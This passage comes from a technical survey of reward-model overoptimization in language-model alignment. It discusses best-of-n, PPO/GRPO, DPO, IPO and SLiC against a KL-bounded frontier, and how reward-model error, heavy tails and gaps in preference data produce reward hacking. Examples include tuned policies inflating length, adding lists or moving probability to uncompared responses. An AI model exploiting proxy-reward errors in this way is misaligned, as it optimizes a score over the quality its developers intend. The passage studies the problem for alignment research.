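Even 10,000 responses are too few to estimate the limit at large KL budgets. The weights cover only the sampled responses, so the estimated KL cannot exceed log 10,000, or 9.2 nats. As λ approaches zero, all the weight moves to the best sample, and the estimated limit becomes the gain from best-of-10,000. For normal rewards that gain is 3.85σ, but the true limit at 9.2 nats is 4.29σ. The sample would probably miss a very rare response with a very high reward, so the estimate is least reliable for the heavy-tailed rewards on which best-of-n does worst.

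### Best-of-n, PPO and GRPO against the limit

Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared the three methods with the estimated frontier on two tasks. The first was summarizing Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, using Pythia-1B, a small open model, and a reward model of the same size trained on human preferences. The second was responding safely to BeaverTails prompts, which are designed to elicit harmful answers, using the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr-7B and a reward model they trained on safety preferences. In each task, they measured success with the same reward model that the methods optimized.

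They trained 56 policies with PPO and GRPO, varying the penalty strength, learning rate and other settings. The table shows the largest reward gain each method reached within the frontier's KL range, which ended at 7.96 nats for TL;DR and 9.14 nats for BeaverTails.

| | TL;DR, Pythia-1B | BeaverTails, Zephyr-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated limit | 0.387 | 2.764 |
| Best-of-n, n up to 10,000 | 0.385 | 2.722 |
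| Best GRPO run | 0.282 | 2.117 |
| Best PPO run | 0.214 | 2.084 |

The best GRPO runs reached 73% and 77% of the limit, and the best PPO runs reached 55% and 75%. PPO's gains on TL;DR ranged from 0.011 to 0.214 depending on its settings. The two best of these runs were so noisy that the researchers left them out of their main plot and used one that reached 0.187 instead.

The near-tie between best-of-n and the limit in this table is weak evidence, because at the far end of the curve the estimated limit is essentially best-of-10,000. The middle of the curve is more informative because the estimate is more reliable there. Best-of-n still lay on or near the estimated limit at every KL in that range, while PPO and GRPO were well below it.

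Monteiro Paes and colleagues see this as a structural limitation of current reinforcement learning methods. Two tasks and two fairly small models are not enough to establish that, though the result agrees with earlier comparisons in which best-of-n needed much less KL than PPO. The estimate stops at about 9 nats, while Gao and colleagues' PPO runs reached much higher KL. Best-of-n is impractical at that level and already takes a lot of compute within the estimated range.

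### Why training falls short of its own optimum

PPO and GRPO with a KL penalty optimize an objective whose exact solution lies on the frontier. Whether they reach it depends on the optimization. If a trained policy π has the same KL from the reference policy as the tilt π_λ, its reward is lower by exactly λ · KL(π ‖ π_λ), whatever caused the two policies to differ.

One cause is that some of the KL comes from changes that do not affect the reward. Each update uses a limited number of sampled responses, so some of its changes to the weights are noise, which can accumulate over thousands of updates. If half of a policy's KL comes from irrelevant changes in wording and the other half is used optimally, its gain under the square-root law is √½, or 71%, of the limit.

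Training can also miss high-reward responses that are rare. The tilt raises the probability of a high-reward response however rare it is, but a policy in training has to produce the response before it can learn from its reward. With 16 samples per prompt, a response with a probability of one in 10,000 will almost never appear early in training, while best-of-10,000 has a 63% chance of drawing it.

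The training loss can also have a different optimum from the stated objective. Tang and Munos showed that some common ways of adding the KL penalty to the loss produce the gradient of another divergence. A run also may not reach the optimum of its loss if it stops early or its learning rate is too high for it to converge.

The KL budget is an average over prompts, and the best policy uses more of it on prompts where the reference policy's rewards vary more. Suppose two equally common prompts have normally distributed rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 3. The best division gives the second prompt nine times as much KL as the first, for an average gain of 2.24√(2K). An equal division gives 2√(2K), about 11% less. Best-of-n with a fixed n uses roughly the same KL on every prompt with long, varied answers, so it loses some reward this way too.

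### The frontier and true quality

When the reward is only a proxy, being close to the frontier doesn't guarantee high true quality. In the three-response example, stopping gradient ascent at 0.21 nats gave a lower proxy reward than the tilt but about twice the true value.

The covariance formula explains how this can happen. With q as true quality and w as the policy's own density ratio, it gives the change in true quality for any policy, including one far from the frontier. Two policies with the same KL and proxy reward can give extra weight to different responses, so their w can covary differently with true quality. The results on TL;DR and BeaverTails therefore don't show whether people would prefer the best-of-n answers to those from PPO or GRPO. Falling short of the frontier was a real loss if the responses that PPO and GRPO failed to promote were as good as their scores implied, but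 it may have helped if the reward model had overrated them.

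## How reward-model error and preference data set the peak

Best-of-n and the exponential tilt choose responses by proxy reward alone, so two responses with the same score get the same boost. Their effect on true quality therefore depends on the average quality of the reference policy's responses at each proxy score. Stronger optimization moves the policy toward higher scores. If average quality keeps rising with the score, true quality never falls, so a peak requires average quality to fall somewhere among the high scores, as it does with the flashy response in the three-response example.

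### Errors that only slow improvement

When true quality and the reward model's error are independent and normally distributed, the error slows improvement but never reverses it, as explained earlier. To see by how much, write the proxy reward as r = v + e, where quality v and error e have standard deviations σ_v and σ_e. A tilt of strength λ raises average true quality by σ_v²/λ and average error by σ_e²/λ, at a KL of (σ_v² + σ_e²)/(2λ²). Eliminating λ gives

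gain in true quality = ρ · σ_v · √(2K), with ρ = σ_v/√(σ_v² + σ_e²),

where K is the KL and ρ is the correlation between true quality and the proxy reward. A perfect proxy has ρ = 1 and reaches the square-root bound. If the error varies as much as quality does, ρ is 0.71, and a policy at 2 nats gains 1.41σ_v instead of 2σ_v. Normal errors that are correlated with quality don't produce a peak either, because average quality is still a straight line in the score. True quality then either rises throughout or falls from the start.

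If quality v and error e are independent, the tilt acts on each separately, even if they are not normally distributed, because exp((v + e)/λ) equals exp(v/λ) · exp(e/λ). This holds provided both factors have finite averages. At a given λ, true quality is then the same as it would be with a perfect reward model, and the error only increases the KL. In a related theorem, *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) states that true quality grows without limit as λ approaches zero if error and quality are independent, neither has a heavy tail, and quality has no upper limit.

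Best-of-n has no such guarantee. Suppose true quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the proxy gives 10 extra points to one response in a thousand, regardless of its quality. Best-of-100 gains 2.27 in true quality, because its samples usually include no response with extra points. Best-of-3,000 gains only 0.89, because its choice is almost always limited to the three or so responses with extra points. With 10,000 samples, about ten responses have extra points, and the best of those ten is usually better than the best of three, so the gain recovers to 1.51.

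### Errors that depend on quality

A peak can appear even when the proxy is right on average at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true quality is again normal with a standard deviation of 1. The proxy adds random error with a standard deviation of 2 to responses whose quality is between −1 and 1, and scores all others exactly. Keeping only the responses above a given proxy score, a simple stand-in for best-of-n, gives the following averages.

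| Lowest score kept | Average true quality |
|---|---|
| No limit | 0.00 |
| 0 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.32 |

Excellent responses are rare, while errors that inflate the scores of mediocre ones are fairly common, so more than 99% of the responses scoring above 4 are mediocre. As the limit rises, average quality approaches 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues say, because better mediocre responses need less error to score highly. Even so, stronger selection never gets back to choosing excellent responses.

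They think dependence between error and quality explains the fall in gold reward that Gao and colleagues measured. Gao and colleagues interpret their β term similarly, but neither group tested this explanation directly.

### Heavy-tailed error

Errors can also be so large that a policy can exploit them while barely changing. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the proxy reward has a heavy tail under the reference policy, policies can achieve arbitrarily high average proxy reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

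The construction raises the total probability of responses whose reward exceeds some large t to c/t, for a constant c. Each of these responses has a reward of at least t, so together they add at least about c to the average reward. The KL is about (c/t) · log(1/P), where P is their original total probability. With a heavy tail, log(1/P) grows more slowly than t, so the KL goes to zero as t increases.

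For example, suppose the chance that the error exceeds t is 1/t³, and a policy raises it to 1/t.

| t | Chance of exceeding t after tuning | KL (nats) | Rise in average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.37 | 1.34 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.082 | 1.48 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.013 | 1.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.0017 | 1.50 |

At 0.0017 nats, the square-root bound limits the change in a light-tailed true quality to about 0.06 of its standard deviation, so nearly all the extra proxy reward is error. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. A KL budget does not prevent it, since the harmful policies are the ones closest to the reference. The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues expect that training would more often increase both the reward and the KL, which could still improve true quality.

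They also analyzed selection above a threshold when the error is heavy-tailed and independent of true quality. As the threshold rises, average true quality can increase at first, but it eventually returns to the reference policy's average. Such error therefore cannot explain a policy that ends up worse than the reference policy.

Current reward models do not seem to have heavy-tailed error, although the evidence is limited. Kwa and colleagues examined two open models, based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B. Starling's rewards looked roughly normal on 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, but the results for random strings of tokens were ambiguous. An adversarial search for high-scoring strings found one with a reward of 2.24, against an average of 0.33. Llama was so unlikely to write this string that producing it 1% of the time would take 13.35 nats of KL divergence, and doing so would raise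 the average reward by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, and a light-tailed reward suggests but does not prove that its error is light-tailed.

Developers can rule out heavy tails by capping the reward, but sometimes a heavy tail is genuine. If a stock-trading agent's reward were capped, its biggest losses would all be penalized equally, however large they were.

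### How the tilt multiplies errors

With light-tailed errors, the penalty strength λ determines how much an error matters. Monteiro Paes and colleagues compare a policy tuned on the proxy with one tuned on the gold reward at the same λ. Since the proxy reward is the gold reward plus an error e, the two tilts are related by

π_proxy(y) ∝ π_gold(y) · exp(e(y)/λ).

Tuning on the proxy produces the ideal policy tilted further by the proxy's error. Overrating a response by one point multiplies its odds against a correctly scored response by e^(1/λ), which is 7.4 at λ = 0.5 and about 22,000 at λ = 0.1. In the three-response example, the proxy overrates the flashy response by 3 points. When 1/λ is 1.2, the flashy response's odds against the good response are 37 times what they would be with a perfect reward model.

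Monteiro Paes and colleagues conclude that the impact of proxy errors grows exponentially as λ falls. This is true of the odds of an overrated response, but not necessarily of the loss in quality. When rewards are bounded, the loss cannot exceed their range, and it is zero if the error is independent of the gold reward. The loss can be large only if the overrated responses are worse than the ones they replace.

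### What best-of-n can lose

Aminian and colleagues bound the regret of best-of-n, meaning how far its true quality falls short of the best possible policy's. For rewards between 0 and R, they prove that

regret ≤ E · (√C_proxy + √C_true) + 2R · √(½ log(1 + (C_proxy − 1)/n)).

E is the largest error the proxy makes on any response. C_proxy is one divided by the reference policy's probability of writing a response with the maximum proxy reward, and C_true is defined the same way for true quality. The second term goes to zero as n grows, because best-of-n eventually finds a response with the maximum proxy reward. The first term doesn't shrink with more samples and remains as long as the proxy has errors.

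The bound is too loose to predict the regret of a real model. If the reference policy writes each kind of top response once in 10,000 tries, both square roots are 100. With rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is then uninformative unless the proxy's worst error is below 0.005. The bound also falls steadily as n increases, so it cannot show where true quality peaks.

Soft best-of-n, which samples one of the n responses in proportion to their tilt weights, has a similar bound. The bound replaces the worst error with an average that gives less weight to rare large errors, and adds a term, λ log C_true, because the method doesn't always take the top response. Which method has the better bound depends on the proxy. Aminian and colleagues tested this with a 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model on prompts meant to elicit harmful answers, using a language model as the judge of true quality. With a weak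 reward model, ordinary best-of-n got worse at large n, and the soft version reduced the decline.

### Gaps in the preference data

A reward model can make large errors on responses that the preference data hardly covers. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. Labelers compare the first response with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the third response has a 27% chance of winning that single comparison.

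If the third response wins its only comparison, the standard loss keeps falling as that response's score rises, so its best-fitting score is infinitely higher than the first response's. A policy tuned hard on this proxy always gives the third response, which has a true reward of zero. The proxy fits the other 1,000 comparisons extremely well, so its average accuracy would barely reveal the problem.

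More data doesn't help if the rare comparison becomes rarer at the same rate. For any dataset of more than 500 comparisons, Zhu and colleagues construct a three-response problem in which the fitted reward model has at least a 9% chance of being arbitrarily bad. Real training usually stops after one pass through the data, so scores stay finite, but the error is in the same direction.

"Iterative Data Smoothing: Mitigating Reward Overfitting and Overoptimization in RLHF" proposes updating the labels as well as the model during training. After each pass through the data, the method replaces the hard labels with softer ones based on the model's own predictions. The model learns frequent comparisons before their labels soften much, while a surprising label that appears only once softens before it can push a score very far. In the paper's simulations and neural-network experiments, this method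 trained better reward models than the standard loss.

### How the peak grows with the number of comparisons

Aouad and colleagues ask how much true quality M comparisons can support at a KL budget of K nats. In their model, every possible response has a true quality drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A new prompt makes each response usable with probability p. The reference policy picks a usable response without knowing its quality, and the tuned policy can consult the comparisons. Its average gain is at most

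σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The limit from K is the square-root bound, and the limit from M comes from the number of responses in the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which an average of 2pM are usable for a new prompt. The data provides no information about any other response, so choosing one gains nothing on average. The policy therefore cannot do better than pick the best usable response in the data.

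Let Z be that response's lead over the average quality, or zero if no such response is above average. For any positive t,

exp(t · E[Z]) ≤ E[exp(tZ)] ≤ (1 + 2pM) · exp(t²σ²/2).

The first step is Jensen's inequality, and the second replaces the largest of the exponentials with their sum. Taking logs and dividing by t gives

E[Z] ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2,

which is smallest when t = √(2 log(1 + 2pM))/σ. Substituting that value gives the bound.

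To show that a policy can come close to this limit, Aouad and colleagues take √(2M) responses and compare every pair. This needs no more than M comparisons and produces a complete ranking. About p√(2M) of the ranked responses are usable for a new prompt. The tuned policy draws e^K of them at random, or takes them all if there are fewer, and returns the highest-ranked one. Its KL is at most the log of the number drawn, so it stays within the budget. The best of s normal draws is about σ√(2 log s) above average when s is large, so the gain is roughly

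σ · √(2 · min{K, log(p√(2M))}).

Since log √M is half of log M, the two limits differ by a factor of about √2 when the data is the bottleneck. With noisy labels, the policy ranks responses by the share of comparisons each one won. The ranking errors become negligible as M grows, so the same law holds.

The law implies steeply diminishing returns to more preference data. If every response is usable for every prompt (p = 1), using 500 times as much data, 300,000 comparisons instead of 600, raises the upper limit by only 37%, from 3.77σ to 5.16σ. The law also suggests a KL budget of about log(pM), beyond which KL has no benefit.

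However, the model doesn't explain why quality falls past that budget. Its proxy scores each response at its expected quality given the data, so a response that nobody compared gets an average score. Responses with a given proxy score therefore have that true quality on average, and true quality levels off instead of falling. For quality to fall, the proxy must give high scores to some responses that the data covers poorly, as in Zhu and colleagues' example.

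### Testing the law

Aouad and colleagues tested the law with the 70-billion-parameter gold model and the 128 test prompts described earlier. For training data, they used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to generate 600 responses to each of 1,000 other prompts, then paired the responses into 300 comparisons per prompt. They trained proxies of each size on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n or the tilt reached.

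They fitted a + b√(log M) to the peak gold reward, where a and b are free constants. The table shows R², the share of the variation that the formula explains, across ten dataset sizes in each setting. In the noisy-label setting, 33.6% of the labels in the largest dataset differed from the clean ones.

| Proxy size | Labels | Best-of-n | Exponential tilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Clean | 0.992 | 0.991 |
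| 0.6 billion | Noisy | 0.951 | 0.947 |
| 1.7 billion | Clean | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | 0.963 | 0.953 |
| 4 billion | Clean | 0.972 | 0.970 |

The close match between the last two columns suggests that the amount of data limits both methods in the same way. For the smallest proxy with clean labels, formulas based on √M and M fit much worse, with R² values of 0.803 and 0.571 under best-of-n.

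√(log M) is harder to distinguish from plain log M. Over this range of M, the two formulas are nearly linear functions of each other, so ten points can barely separate them. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxies, log M reached 0.990 with clean labels. With noisy labels it fitted slightly better than √(log M), at 0.954 for best-of-n and 0.949 for the tilt. None of these differences between the formulas was statistically significant. For the larger proxies with clean labels, √(log M) fitted significantly better.

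The datasets also grew by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt. The smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest 1,000, so some of the improvement may come from the variety of prompts instead of the number of comparisons. Collecting more labels on the same prompts might produce a different curve. The fits are to the height of the peak and do not test whether the best KL budget grows like log M.

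On the four prompts Aouad and colleagues examined, the gold rewards had a longer tail of low scores than of high ones, rather than the normal distribution the theory assumes. The law still fitted, which makes it more useful as a practical guide, though all of the evidence comes from one gold model and one family of proxies.

### Several reward models instead of one

Developers can also reduce the proxy's error without collecting more labels by using an ensemble, which scores each response with several reward models and combines the scores. If the models' errors differ, a response that one model scores far too high will get a more moderate combined score.

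Coste and colleagues also tested their five-model ensembles with best-of-n, up to n = 12,500, which is 8.4 nats by the standard formula. Besides the lowest score and the disagreement penalty, they tried the plain mean of the five scores. With 44-million-parameter proxies, ensembles improved the final gold reward over the average single model by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with 25% of labels wrong. Of the three methods, only the mean still overoptimized with noisy labels.

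The percentages overstate the improvement. When Coste and colleagues used the gold model to compare answers prompt by prompt, the noisy-label ensembles beat a single model about 58% of the time. With 1.3-billion-parameter proxies, ensembles won 72% of the time using the mean and 74% using the disagreement penalty. Most of the benefit came from the first four models.

The best-of-n results are a fair comparison at equal KL, because the standard formula for KL depends only on n. They show that a better proxy raises the true-quality curve instead of just moving a policy along it. The PPO results are harder to interpret because Coste and colleagues measured KL with the k2 estimator, which is badly biased when policies are far apart.

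*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) examined where the differences between reward models come from. The team pretrained five copies of T5, a small language model, from scratch and fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size. All 25 had similar accuracy on ordinary validation data. But when one of the 3-billion-parameter models chose the best of 64 summaries, it scored its choices 2.88 on average. Models with the same pretraining scored those summaries 2.63 on average, and models with different pretraining scored them 2.35. Models with the same pretraining therefore share some errors, so an ensemble of them corrects less than an ensemble of models with different pretraining.

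The table shows how often a larger T5 reward model scored the chosen response above one from the untuned policy. In each row, n is fixed, so the nominal KL is too.

| Task (3-billion-parameter proxies) | Single model | Five fine-tunings | Five pretrainings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, best-of-64 | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |
| Dialogue, best-of-32 | 77.9% | 80.5% | 81.6% |

The larger T5 model was trained on the same preference data as the proxies, so it may share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with PaLM 2, a general language model that was not trained on this data. Both kinds of ensemble still beat single models, but ensembles with separately pretrained members were significantly better than the other kind only on summaries.

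An ensemble of reward models may do no better than one larger model. On summaries, an ensemble of five separately pretrained 770-million-parameter models won 85.0% of comparisons, almost the same as a single 3-billion-parameter model. An ensemble of five 220-million-parameter models won 72.1%, compared with 79.2% for a single 770-million-parameter model. Ensembles make most sense for a developer who is already using the largest reward model available.

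Reinforcement learning pushes policies further from the reference, and in that setting ensembles delayed overoptimization but did not eliminate it. The next table shows the average reward the larger T5 model gave to dialogue policies trained against 220-million-parameter proxies. Each ensemble used the mean of its members' rewards.

| λ | Single model | Five fine-tunings | Five pretrainings |
|---|---|---|---|
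| 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

Pretraining the ensemble members separately raised the peak and moved it to a weaker penalty, but quality still fell when the penalty was weakened further. These rows compare policies at equal λ, which does not guarantee equal KL. Separately pretrained ensembles also gave better results than single models when results were plotted against measured KL. The reinforcement learning runs showed more overoptimization when evaluated with PaLM 2 than with the T5 judge.

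### Errors that every member shares

Averaging reward models removes only the errors that differ between them. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that a policy tuned on the mean of n reward models approaches the quality of one tuned on the gold reward, with a gap that shrinks like 1/√n. Their proof assumes that the models' errors average to zero on every response, so it doesn't cover a bias that all the models share.

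In the normal model from earlier in this section, error that reward models share limits the gain from averaging them. Suppose true quality has a variance of 1, and each reward model's error has a shared part with variance 0.25 and an individual part with variance 0.75. A single reward model's correlation with true quality is then 0.71. Averaging five raises it to 0.85, which increases the gain at any KL by 20%. Averaging an infinite number would raise it only to 0.89, for a gain 26% larger than a single model's. This may be why Coste and colleagues saw little improvement beyond four models.

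Eisenstein and colleagues read their tuned policies' outputs and found several errors that the reward models shared. In the preference data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected dialogue responses contained lists. After tuning on an ensemble, about 50% of responses did. Summaries doubled in length, as did the passages they copied from the original post. On a third task, which rewarded factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary has fewer facts to get wrong. Tuning on individual reward models produced similar changes, so penalizing disagreement between the models would not have prevented them.

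Training five full reward models takes a lot of compute, and pretraining five takes far more. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes several designs that need less. One uses a single network with several output layers, another trains small add-on modules called LoRA adapters, and a third averages the weights of several reward models into one. In one comparison it cites, LoRA ensembles resisted reward hacking better than ensembles that differed only in their output layers. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the LoRA and weight-averaging work relies on a single pretrained model, so it lacks the variety that made their own best ensembles work.

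## Training on preferences directly with DPO, IPO and SLiC

Direct alignment algorithms have no separate reward model. The policy itself has to represent the rewards it learns from the preference pairs, so a developer cannot reduce the proxy's errors by using a larger reward model or averaging several.

### Three losses on one margin

As derived earlier, DPO solves the exponential tilt formula for the reward and keeps only λ log(π/π₀), because the other term cancels in every comparison. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proved that dropping this term loses no generality, since any set of Bradley-Terry preferences can be represented by the log ratio of some policy.

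For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, define the margin

h = log(π(y_w | x)/π₀(y_w | x)) − log(π(y_l | x)/π₀(y_l | x)).

This is how far tuning has raised the log odds of the preferred response against the rejected one. DPO uses λh where a reward model would use the difference between two scores. IPO (identity preference optimization) and SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) also use λh and change only the function applied to it. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues write the three losses as

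DPO: −log σ(λh)

IPO: (λh − 1)²

SLiC: max(0, 1 − λh).

To see the difference, suppose many people compare the same two responses. The table gives the value of λh that minimizes the average loss.

| Share preferring the first response | DPO | IPO | SLiC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.20 | 1 |
| 73% | 0.99 | 0.46 | 1 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 100% | No limit | 1 | 1 or more |

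A pair with only one label falls in the last row. DPO's loss on it keeps falling however large the margin becomes, while IPO's loss rises again once λh passes 1. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives this as the reason IPO keeps a policy closer to its reference. This limit on the margin is loose when λ is small. At λ = 0.05, λh reaches 1 only when tuning has multiplied the odds of the preferred response over the other by e^20, about 485 million.

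DPO restrains the policy more weakly. Each update raises the log probability of y_w and lowers that of y_l, with a weight proportional to σ(−λh). This factor is 0.5 at the start, 0.12 when λh reaches 2 and 0.02 when it reaches 4. For λh to reach 2, the margin h must be 4 at λ = 0.5 but 200 at λ = 0.01, so a policy with a weak penalty can move much further before the updates become small. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

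### What the proxy is

The average implicit reward gives no information about overoptimization, and neither does the policy's position relative to the proxy frontier for that reward, even though the implicit reward, λ log(π/π₀), is the obvious candidate for the proxy reward. Its average over the policy's own responses is λ · KL(π ‖ π₀) by definition, so at a fixed λ it rises linearly with KL regardless of quality. A DPO policy is also always the exact exponential tilt of π₀ by its own implicit reward, so it always lies on that frontier.

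An experimenter can instead measure how well the policy fits the preference pairs, using the training loss or the accuracy of the implicit reward, meaning the share of pairs where the preferred response gets the higher implicit reward. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that reward hacking is not well defined for these methods. They look for cases where true quality falls as KL grows, and call this overoptimization.

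### Responses missing from the data

The three losses depend on the policy only through the margins of pairs in the dataset. Take the plain, good and flashy responses again, and suppose that labelers compared only plain with good. Training then multiplies the odds of good against plain by 3.32, as the tilt with 1/λ = 1.2 did. Both of these policies satisfy that condition:

| | Plain | Good | Flashy | KL (nats) | True value |
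|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | 0.743 | 0.247 | 0.010 | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| Second policy | 0.075 | 0.025 | 0.900 | 3.83 | −0.88 |

Policies that give the same odds between the compared responses have the same loss under DPO, IPO and SLiC. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues show that, under fairly mild conditions, infinitely many policies minimize the loss while giving probability to responses outside the data. In their simplest case, the dataset labels one pair of responses twice, preferring a different response each time. The loss is lowest whenever tuning leaves the odds between those two responses unchanged, even if nearly all the probability has moved to a third response that isn't in the data.

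*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that DPO has a unique solution when the pairs come from a distribution that gives every response some probability. But real datasets contain only a tiny fraction of the possible responses.

A reward model trained on the same pairs would also have to extrapolate to score the flashy response. But reinforcement learning with a KL penalty samples from the policy, so the flashy responses would appear in its samples and the penalty would subtract λ × 3.83 from the second policy's objective. Ordinary DPO never samples from the policy during training, so its loss does not reflect the change.

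Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues tested this on a small artificial tree task with three choices at each step. They fine-tuned a recurrent network on three sequences, then trained it on a single preference between two of them. All three losses moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data, usually concentrating it on a few. This happened for λ from 0.01 to 0.5, and repeated DPO runs were noisy.

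Training on real text often lowers the probability of the preferred responses as well as the rejected ones. This is partly because developers often fine-tune the reference policy on the preferred responses first. The average log ratio of those responses is then roughly −KL(π₀ ‖ π), which has to fall once the policy moves away from the reference. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues plotted win rate against this quantity and found that win rate again rose before it fell. The policy can therefore improve while the preferred responses become less probable, at least up to a point.

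### Sixty-three training runs

Their main experiment used the TL;DR summarization task and Pythia models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. After supervised fine-tuning, they trained each model with each of the three losses at seven penalty strengths, for one pass over 92,000 preference pairs. GPT-4 Turbo then compared the models' summaries of 256 held-out posts with the summaries in the dataset. A win rate near 50% on 256 posts has a standard error of about three points, so the shape of the curve has to be judged from many runs together.

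Win rate rose and then fell with KL under all three losses. At weak penalties, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter runs did best after about a quarter of the data (about 180 of 720 training steps), then got worse as KL continued to grow. This was shortly after the learning rate finished warming up at step 150. Stopping after one pass through the data, a common precaution against overfitting, would have been far too late. Rafailov and colleagues saw the same rise and fall with DPO and SLiC when they trained Gemma 2 2B on Anthropic's dialogue data.

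DPO and SLiC performed similarly. IPO reached a lower KL at the same λ and overoptimized less, and with the largest model it showed little or no decline. The lower KL alone could explain this. This is a good reason to prefer IPO when λ is hard to tune, but it doesn't establish that IPO gives better summaries than DPO at the same KL.

Model size had a larger effect. At the same λ, the 1-billion-parameter model reached a much higher KL than the others, overoptimized almost immediately and produced much worse summaries. Here the curves themselves differ between model sizes, although each model's KL is measured from its own reference policy. Gao and colleagues found that policy size barely affected where gold reward peaked when the reward model was fixed, but they found more overoptimization with smaller reward models. In DPO the policy also serves as the reward model, so a smaller policy means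 a smaller reward model.

Rafailov and colleagues fitted Gao and colleagues' logarithmic formula for reinforcement learning, using win rate in place of gold reward. The formula's root-mean-square error was half that of a quadratic in KL, but about the same as that of a quadratic in √KL, the best-of-n formula. The data therefore support a win rate that rises and then falls as KL increases, but they don't show whether the logarithmic or the best-of-n formula is more accurate. The two formulas predict very different declines at high KL.

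Length was one possible cause of the overoptimization, since DPO tends to exaggerate any preference for length in its data. Rafailov and colleagues trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model with an added correction for length. The corrected models won more often after adjusting for length, but they did worse than ordinary DPO at low KL and still overoptimized, perhaps even more. Length also predicted the implicit reward better in the smallest model than in the larger ones, and better at small KL budgets than at large ones. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that a policy with little capacity or a small KL budget relies on the simplest features first.

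None of the usual training statistics identified the best checkpoint. With DPO and SLiC, the implicit reward's accuracy had almost no relation to win rate. IPO showed a weak positive relation, but only because larger models were better on both measures, and it disappeared among models of the same size. The training loss was no more useful. To find the best checkpoint, a developer has to generate responses at several checkpoints and have people or a model judge them.

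### Variants that adapt the penalty

*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) introduces ε-DPO, which adjusts λ for each preference pair instead of using one value for all of them. The method estimates how well slightly weaker and stronger penalties would separate the two responses in a pair, which takes little computation because it combines the next-token scores of the current and reference policies. If the separation improves steadily as λ falls, the pair gets λ/(1 + ε), and if it improves steadily as λ rises, the pair gets λ/(1 − ε). Otherwise λ stays the same. The average of these values over the batch becomes the starting λ for the next step.

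Lee and colleagues compared ε-DPO with DPO on Anthropic's dialogue data, using Gemma 2 2B and four starting values of λ from 0.5 to 0.01. An automated ranking model, PairRM, judged the responses. The best ε-DPO policy had a higher win rate than the best DPO policy. This suggests that ε-DPO has a higher curve of win rate against KL, since DPO also had four chances to stop at a good KL. However, four points per method are too few to locate a peak well, and no people judged the results. Lee and colleagues also tested TR-DPO, which periodically moves the reference policy toward the current one. It used more KL than the other two methods and had a lower win rate than ε-DPO at the same KL.

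*AlphaDPO* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapts a different part of the loss. It builds on SimPO, which uses no reference policy and trains the preferred response's average log probability per token to exceed the rejected one's by a fixed amount. AlphaDPO raises that amount for pairs whose margin h is already above average. Across four checkpoints, its win rate fell only modestly as KL grew. On one version of Llama 3 8B, its final length-adjusted win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark was 58.7%, compared with 55.6% for SimPO.

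It is hard to tell whether AlphaDPO moved the curve of quality against KL, because Wu and colleagues measured KL on the dataset's preferred and rejected responses instead of the policy's own. A policy that had shifted toward responses missing from the data could look closer to its reference on that measure than it was.

### Online against offline training

DPO, IPO and SLiC can all train either offline, on a fixed dataset, or online, on the current policy's own responses. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared the two forms using the IPO loss. An 11-billion-parameter gold preference model labeled the data and judged the results. The offline policies trained directly on the labeled pairs, while the online policies trained against a 770-million-parameter proxy fitted to the same pairs, so the online method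 had no extra gold labels.

On all four datasets (summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and chatbot conversations), win rate rose and then fell with KL for both online and offline training. Online training generally had the higher win rate at the same KL, and its peak was higher on every dataset, most clearly on summarization and helpfulness. This was despite a setup that favored offline training, since Tang and colleagues pooled offline runs with several learning rates, penalties and durations but used one configuration online. These results are much stronger evidence that the curves differ than a higher final score would be.

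They then looked for the cause by training offline on all the responses from an online run. Using the responses in the same order reproduced the online run almost exactly. Mild shuffling did no harm, but thorough shuffling made the result little better than ordinary offline training, except on the chatbot conversations. Policies trained offline on pairs from the final online policy barely improved on the supervised model, even though those responses were far better than the originals.

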